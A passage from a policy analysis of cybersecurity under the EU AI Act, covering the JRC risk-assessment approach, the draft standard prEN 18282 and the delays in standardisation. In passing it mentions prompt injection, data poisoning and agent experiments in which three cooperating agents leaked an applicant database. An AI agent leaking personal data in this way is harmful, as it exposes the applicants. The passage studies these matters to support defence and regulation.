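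Agents also make the procedure itself harder to apply. Gardhouse and her co-authors argue that the AI Act rests on a tacit assumption that systems have clear boundaries at deployment and fairly stable risks. The Joint Research Centre procedure rests on much the same assumption, because it starts from a description of the architecture. An agent that picks its own tools and calls on other agents has no fixed architecture to describe. A provider can restore one by restricting the tools and the connections between agents, but this further reduces the agent's usefulness.

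### Whether the final law supports the approach

Sanchez and his co-authors analysed the 2021 proposal, and the final Act gives their critics some new grounds to disagree. Some legal scholars read Article 15(5) as requiring providers to assess each component individually, including models. The paragraph's list of attacks on models lends some support to this reading, since a provider can hardly address these attacks without examining the model.

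The Joint Research Centre procedure examines the components as well as the whole system. The disagreement is over a model that is weak on its own but well protected by the rest of the system. Here the whole-system reading seems stronger, because Article 15's requirement applies to the system. The agent experiments also show why judging components separately would be a poor final test. GPT-4.1 would fail on its own, but no attack succeeded once multi-CaMeL protected it. The three agents with the applicant database would each have passed, but they leaked the data when they worked together.

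Another objection is that organisational measures may not count towards the cybersecurity requirement. On the European Commission's *Article 15* page, paragraph 4 requires "technical and organisational measures" for robustness, while paragraph 5, on cybersecurity, mentions only "technical solutions". Lawyers often treat such a difference within one article as deliberate. If it is, the example of the locally run system is weaker, because that system's protection comes partly from trained staff and rules about who may use it.

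Recital 76 suggests that organisational measures can count too. In the version at artificialintelligenceact.eu, it calls for "suitable measures, such as security controls", taking into account the underlying computer infrastructure as appropriate. Paragraph 5 also requires technical solutions that suit "the relevant circumstances", which surely include a trained operator working in a locked room. The paragraph does not forbid organisational measures, but a cautious provider would not rely on them alone and would, for example, enforce a rule about authorised users with a login system.

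Article 55 is the clearest change since 2021. It requires providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk to ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure, according to *Article 55*, the law firm Mishcon de Reya's online edition of the text. The Act presumes systemic risk in models trained with more than 10^25 computing operations, a threshold that is under review according to the European Commission's *General purpose AI obligations under AI Act*. The proposal contained no such duty. The first guiding principle no longer describes the whole Act, because some cybersecurity duties now apply directly to models.

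The principle still holds as a reading of Article 15, because Article 55 places a separate duty on a different group of companies and largely concerns different threats. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 115* covers threats such as theft or leaks of the model, and suggests protecting it through access controls and operational security, among other measures. Even when the law protects a model, then, much of the protection is outside the model itself. The European Commission's *Recital 114* page adds that providers covered by Article 55 must also carry out adversarial testing, and that their duties apply whether they offer the model on its own or as part of a product.

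For a company that builds a high-risk product on such a model, Article 55 helps but doesn't replace the company's own duty. The model's provider may guard the weights well and test the model thoroughly, but it can't know which files a customer's agent will read or which actions the agent may take. The company knows those things but often knows little about how the model was trained or tested. A cybersecurity risk assessment under Article 15 needs both kinds of knowledge. Gardhouse and her co-authors argue that agents widen this information gap between model providers, system providers and the organisations that use the products.

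## Compliance through standards, and how the approach was received

A provider can use a risk assessment to work out which attacks matter, but not how much protection the authorities will accept. In 2020 Sanchez and his co-authors hoped to settle this through certification, and by 2023 they were relying on harmonised standards. The cybersecurity standard was still a draft in July 2026 and covers only part of what they asked for.

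### From certificates to standards

In their 2020 report, Hamon, Junklewitz and Sanchez proposed certifying AI components based on a risk assessment and extensive testing. A certificate might have an expiry date, which makes sense because new attacks can invalidate earlier test results. A human would have to make the decision where no safe technical solution existed.

The three authors also wanted standard ways to assess models' robustness. By 2023 the JRC authors read the legal requirement as applying to the system, so a robustness score could be only one of several pieces of evidence. A certificate for the fracture detector's model alone would be identical for the hospital product and the public website, and would mislead the buyers of one of them.

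### What the Commission asked for

The European Commission first asked CEN and CENELEC for AI standards in May 2023, more than a year before the Act entered into force. The work went to JTC 21, a joint technical committee the two bodies had set up in 2021. CEN and CENELEC reported significant delays in September 2024, and the final Act differed from the proposal, so the Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025) replaced the first request. It set a deadline of 31 August 2025, ten weeks later, and expires on 28 February 2027.

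Under the new request, the cybersecurity standard must cover every element of Article 15(5). Like the other standards, it must also take account of the "state of the art". The Commission defines this as a developed stage of technical capability that is based on consolidated findings and "is accepted as good practice in technology". Adversarial training is probably established enough to meet this definition, but the large certified networks of 2026 probably are not.

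This definition spares providers from having to adopt every new defense, but it also limits what a standard can demand. If good practice is weak against some attack, a standard based on it may be weak too. To avoid this problem, Sanchez and his co-authors used the October 2024 Joint Research Centre brief to ask for more than a list of techniques. They wanted the standard to require a security risk assessment and a mitigation plan, define security objectives, and specify how providers should test whether they have met those objectives. They said the objectives should apply mainly at system level, especially where measures against weaknesses in models or datasets cannot be perfectly effective. The brief cites the 2023 report on this point.

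The brief also makes a more general demand that matters for cybersecurity, calling for standards that start from risks to individuals. Existing international standards mostly protect the objectives of the organisation that uses AI, whereas the Act protects people's health, safety and fundamental rights. A data leak may damage a hospital's finances and reputation, but a missed fracture harms a patient even if the hospital loses nothing.

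### From a draft to a legal presumption

European Commission officials follow the drafting but do not take part in it. In reply to an inquiry by the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, the Commission said that seven of its representatives were registered as observers and counsellors in JTC 21. They explain the law to the experts and try to spot defects early. After the Commission has reviewed a finished standard and cited it in the Official Journal, the European Parliament or a member state can still object, and the Commission can then restrict or withdraw the reference.

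The presumption of conformity applies only to what a standard covers, so each harmonised standard must have an annex that matches its clauses to the articles of the Act. Under the 2025 request, a standard that depends on a second standard must include a clear statement of that dependence and may not be presented as covering the legal requirements that the second one addresses. A provider therefore has to check the annex to see whether one standard covers all of Article 15(5).

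A provider that uses methods no standard covers has to show for itself that its system complies, mainly through the technical documentation. Article 11 of the Act requires this documentation to demonstrate compliance and to give authorities enough information to check it. For the fracture detector, the provider would in practice have to document who can reach the input, which attacks it considered, why it chose its defenses, and how they performed in tests.

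The lack of a standard can also affect who assesses a product. Some EU product laws let a manufacturer assess its own product if it has applied harmonised standards. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July 2026, lets the manufacturer of a high-risk AI product use that option only if it has also applied harmonised standards, or common specifications adopted by the Commission, covering all the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. If neither exists for even one requirement, such as cybersecurity, the manufacturer cannot use the option.

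### What the draft cybersecurity standard contains

CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), or prEN 18282, is the draft standard meant to support Article 15(5). A working group of JTC 21 prepared it, and the standards bodies sent it out for comment in May 2026, more than eight months after the deadline in the Commission's request. The German edition, DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), appeared on 15 May, with comments open until 15 July. Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), an overview from Luxembourg's standards portal, still listed the draft as under development in July. The result of the consultation remains unconfirmed.

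The draft's structure closely resembles the procedure in the 2023 report. A provider determines the circumstances in which the system operates, identifies vulnerabilities and threats, assesses the risks, selects measures, tests them and documents the result. The clauses on measures closely follow Article 15(5). They have a separate part for each weakness the Act lists, and each part is divided into the steps from prevention to control.

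The testing clauses cover adversarial testing, assumptions about what the attacker knows, red-team exercises (simulated attacks by testers) and acceptance criteria. Another clause covers the life-cycle events that trigger testing. It seems to serve much the same purpose as the expiry date proposed in 2020, except that a change to the product can make a test result out of date before any fixed date.

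Some of the draft's definitions go further than the wording of the Act. It defines direct and indirect prompt injection, neither of which Article 15 names. Its definition of data poisoning covers tampering with data that a system retrieves while running, as well as with training data, which is important for agents that look things up. But the clause on threats to generative AI takes up about a page at most, while evasion gets more than two. A page is probably too little, given how hard agents are to protect.

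Two of the draft's four guiding principles resemble ideas in Sanchez and his co-authors' work. One is that nobody can eliminate all cybersecurity risks, so the standard offers no guarantee against every attack. The other is that defenses are more mature for some types of AI system than for others. If a particular technique is "not reasonably attainable", the provider may use alternative measures and justify them in the technical documentation.

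This flexibility is sensible when the rest of the product protects the model well, but harder to defend when no adequate alternative exists. The 2020 report would have left such cases to a human, and the 2023 report accepted that some systems might be unable to comply at all. The draft is more lenient in tone. The provider, who wants to sell the product, writes the justification, so the acceptance criteria need to be strict enough for an assessor to reject a poor one.

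The draft also partly resolves the dispute over organisational measures. Its scope includes both organisational and technical solutions, and it defines a control as a measure of either kind. However, the recommended organisational controls are in an informative annex, which contains advice and no requirements, so relying on them alone still carries legal risk.

The draft differs most from the JRC position in dealing only with AI-specific security. Conventional measures for servers, networks and other software remain necessary, but the draft leaves them to other standards, which is reasonable because established standards already cover them. Yet the 2023 report's main argument was that conventional and AI-specific measures have to compensate for each other, and a provider that works through two separate documents may never compare them. In the hospital, the decision to do without adversarial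 training depends on how well the network keeps outsiders away. Somebody has to connect the two assessments, and the draft assigns this to the AI system's general risk management process.

The draft also fits poorly with the brief's demand about individuals. Its introduction mentions harm to health, safety and fundamental rights, but it defines cybersecurity risk in terms of "loss or disruption", and a note to that definition, adapted from an information-security standard, refers to harm to an organisation. The draft separately repeats the Act's broader definition of risk, so a careful reader can reconcile the two definitions. A provider used to ordinary information security could still protect the company's assets and pay too little attention to the patient.

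### The link to the Cyber Resilience Act

The general cybersecurity law that Recital 77 refers to is the Cyber Resilience Act. In 2025, the Commission asked the standards bodies to take due account of that law's essential requirements when they write the AI cybersecurity standard.

The AI Act itself has also linked its cybersecurity requirements to the Cyber Resilience Act since July 2026, through the new Article 42(3). A high-risk system that falls under the Cyber Resilience Act and meets the conditions in Article 12(1) of that law counts as complying with the cybersecurity requirements in Article 15 of the AI Act. This applies only to the extent that the manufacturer's declaration of conformity covers the Article 15 requirements. The rule was already in the Cyber Resilience Act, and the European Parliament and Council say they repeated it to make it more visible.

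A law about whole products can therefore satisfy a requirement for AI systems, which fits the first guiding principle well. But a manufacturer may treat the declaration as a formality and never examine the model. Recital 77 is a good argument against this because it refers to data poisoning and adversarial attacks. It would be safer if the standards for the Cyber Resilience Act also covered those attacks, or if manufacturers used prEN 18282 alongside those standards.

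### More time, and some exceptions

In the October 2024 brief, Sanchez and his co-authors warned that the standards had to be available well before August 2026, when the first obligations for high-risk systems were due to apply. The standards were not ready in time, and the European Parliament and Council changed the dates, citing delays in preparing the standards and in setting up national authorities and conformity assessment.

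Systems in the eight listed areas, such as education, now have until 2 December 2027 to comply, sixteen months longer than planned. AI in products such as medical devices, including the fracture detector, has until 2 August 2028, a year longer than planned. The dates are fixed, so they will not move automatically if the standards are late again.

The amended Act also exempts products already on the market. If a company sells the first unit of a high-risk system before the relevant date, it can keep selling the same type and model without meeting the new obligations, as long as it does not significantly change the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. This rule is awkward for cybersecurity, because a product can become less secure while its design stays the same. A new attack on the fracture detector would be a reason to repeat the risk assessment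 under the JRC procedure, but it would not bring an exempt product under Article 15.

For product-related AI, the Commission can also limit the AI Act's requirements where other EU law gives equivalent or higher protection. It must specify these cases by 2 August 2027. The cybersecurity requirements for some medical products may therefore change again before they apply.

The new regulation also lists technology codes for the organisations that assess AI systems. "Agentic AI" falls under a code for emerging technologies. Assessors will be able to apply for designation in this field, but there is still no method for deciding whether an agent is secure.

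### Reception by institutions

Other documents also recommend risk assessment and layered protection, but much of that agreement has explanations other than support for Sanchez and his co-authors. For example, ENISA published a report on AI cybersecurity and standardisation in March 2023, six months before the JRC report, so ENISA's report cannot have been a response. ENISA had already worked with the JRC on self-driving cars in 2021, and the two institutions probably influenced each other.

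AESIA, the Spanish supervisory agency, refers in its guidance to the forthcoming European standards. This fits the approach, but a supervisor would have to deal with standards even without the JRC's work on cybersecurity, because the AI Act itself gives them their role. ETSI is involved less directly, through the Commission's 2025 request, which requires CEN and CENELEC to take ETSI's work into account where appropriate, particularly for the cybersecurity standard, and to try to cooperate with it. This is a reason to expect ETSI's ideas in the final text, but it doesn't show what ETSI thinks of the JRC report.

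The clearest citation of the 2023 report is in the 2024 brief, but both are JRC documents that Sanchez co-wrote, so the citation is evidence of a consistent position, not of outside approval.

JTC 21 is the most likely place for the approach to have had real influence. According to the European Commission, the JRC previously helped it monitor the committee's work, and CEN and CENELEC treated JRC representatives as an institutional stakeholder. In February 2025, about a dozen officials from the Commission's digital department and the JRC reviewed and commented on all the draft standards for the Act, which gave the JRC a direct opportunity to influence the cybersecurity draft. Whether Sanchez took part is unconfirmed, and most of what that draft shares with the 2023 report could also have come from Article 15 or ordinary security practice.

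### Objections to relying on standards

Casarosa (2024) raises the problem of unreliable standards, and the record since then gives reason for concern. The standards bodies missed their deadline, and in October 2025 they adopted what they call an exceptional and temporary measure to speed up the work. According to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), a standard can skip the formal vote if the public consultation is positive, and the experts will then address the comments in the next version. If prEN 18282 takes this route, its first edition may still contain a serious gap even if a reviewer found it in June 2026.

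The Commission's review is the main safeguard against this. Its staff, with support from the JRC, plan to check whether each standard gives the level of protection the law requires. The Commission can refuse to cite a poor standard, but that would leave providers without a presumption of conformity as the new deadlines approach, so it will face considerable pressure to accept an imperfect one. Once it cites a standard, authorities who challenge a product that follows it have to show that the product does not conform.

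Tamponi and colleagues (2025) criticise the robustness requirements as vague. Sanchez and his co-authors partly agree. They write in the brief that standards may be unable to prescribe how to measure robustness for every system, and ask instead for clear criteria for choosing measures and clear testing conditions. Some openness is unavoidable, because no single limit on pixel changes suits both the hospital and the public website. But the method should be definite enough that two competent assessors examining the same product usually reach the same result. A standard that only tells the provider to choose a suitable threshold would not be definite enough.

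It is also unclear which document will cover robustness. AESIA's guide listed prEN 18229-2 as the standard on accuracy and robustness, but Luxembourg's July 2026 overview lists it under transparency. The overview includes a standard on accuracy for computer vision but no general one on robustness, though it is limited to standards it describes as major. The brief called for the cybersecurity and robustness standards to refer to each other, which is difficult while the robustness standard has no clear place in the programme.

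Gornet and Maxwell (2024) address the wider choice to regulate AI through technical standards. One difficulty is that such standards can contain political decisions. Engineers can measure how often an attack on the fracture detector succeeds, but they have no special authority to decide how many missed fractures are acceptable. The objection is probably weaker for cybersecurity than for discrimination, since more of the work is technical and good practice is better established. It still applies to the acceptance criteria, which set how much risk patients should bear.

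Who writes the standards therefore matters. *Bias baked in* (2025), a report by Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that investigates corporate lobbying, describes the standard-setting bodies for AI as heavily skewed towards the technology industry. In July 2025 the group complained to the European Ombudsman. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, make consultants disclose their clients, and open the minutes and working documents to the public. It also asked for a better balance of interests. The group had earlier requested some of these documents, and the Commission had answered that it did not receive the agendas and minutes directly and held no documents showing the affiliations.

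The legal argument relies on two judgments of the EU's Court of Justice. In *James Elliott Construction* (2016) the court treated harmonised standards as part of EU law, and in *Public.Resource.Org* (2024) it found an overriding public interest in their disclosure. The Commission accepts that it must monitor the process and check the final drafts, but it regards standardisation as a private, consensus-based activity whose technical content it may not dictate. In a letter of 30 April 2026, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, noted that the 2024 judgment concerned finished standards and that the court had not decided whether the public may also see agendas, minutes and lists of participants.

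Anjinho closed the case on 25 November 2026 without finding maladministration. According to the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), the Commission has taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, reviews the substance of standards before approving them, and is working to involve civil society more. She still encouraged the Commission to use the means it has to make the bodies' procedures more transparent, and made several suggestions.

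The decision clears the Commission's conduct, but it does not show that JTC 21 is balanced or that its standards are good. Having many industry experts on the committee helps with cybersecurity, because companies that build and defend AI products know a lot about how attacks work in practice. But those companies would also have to pay to meet strict acceptance criteria. Publishing the affiliations and minutes would let outsiders see who argued for which threshold without excluding any experts.
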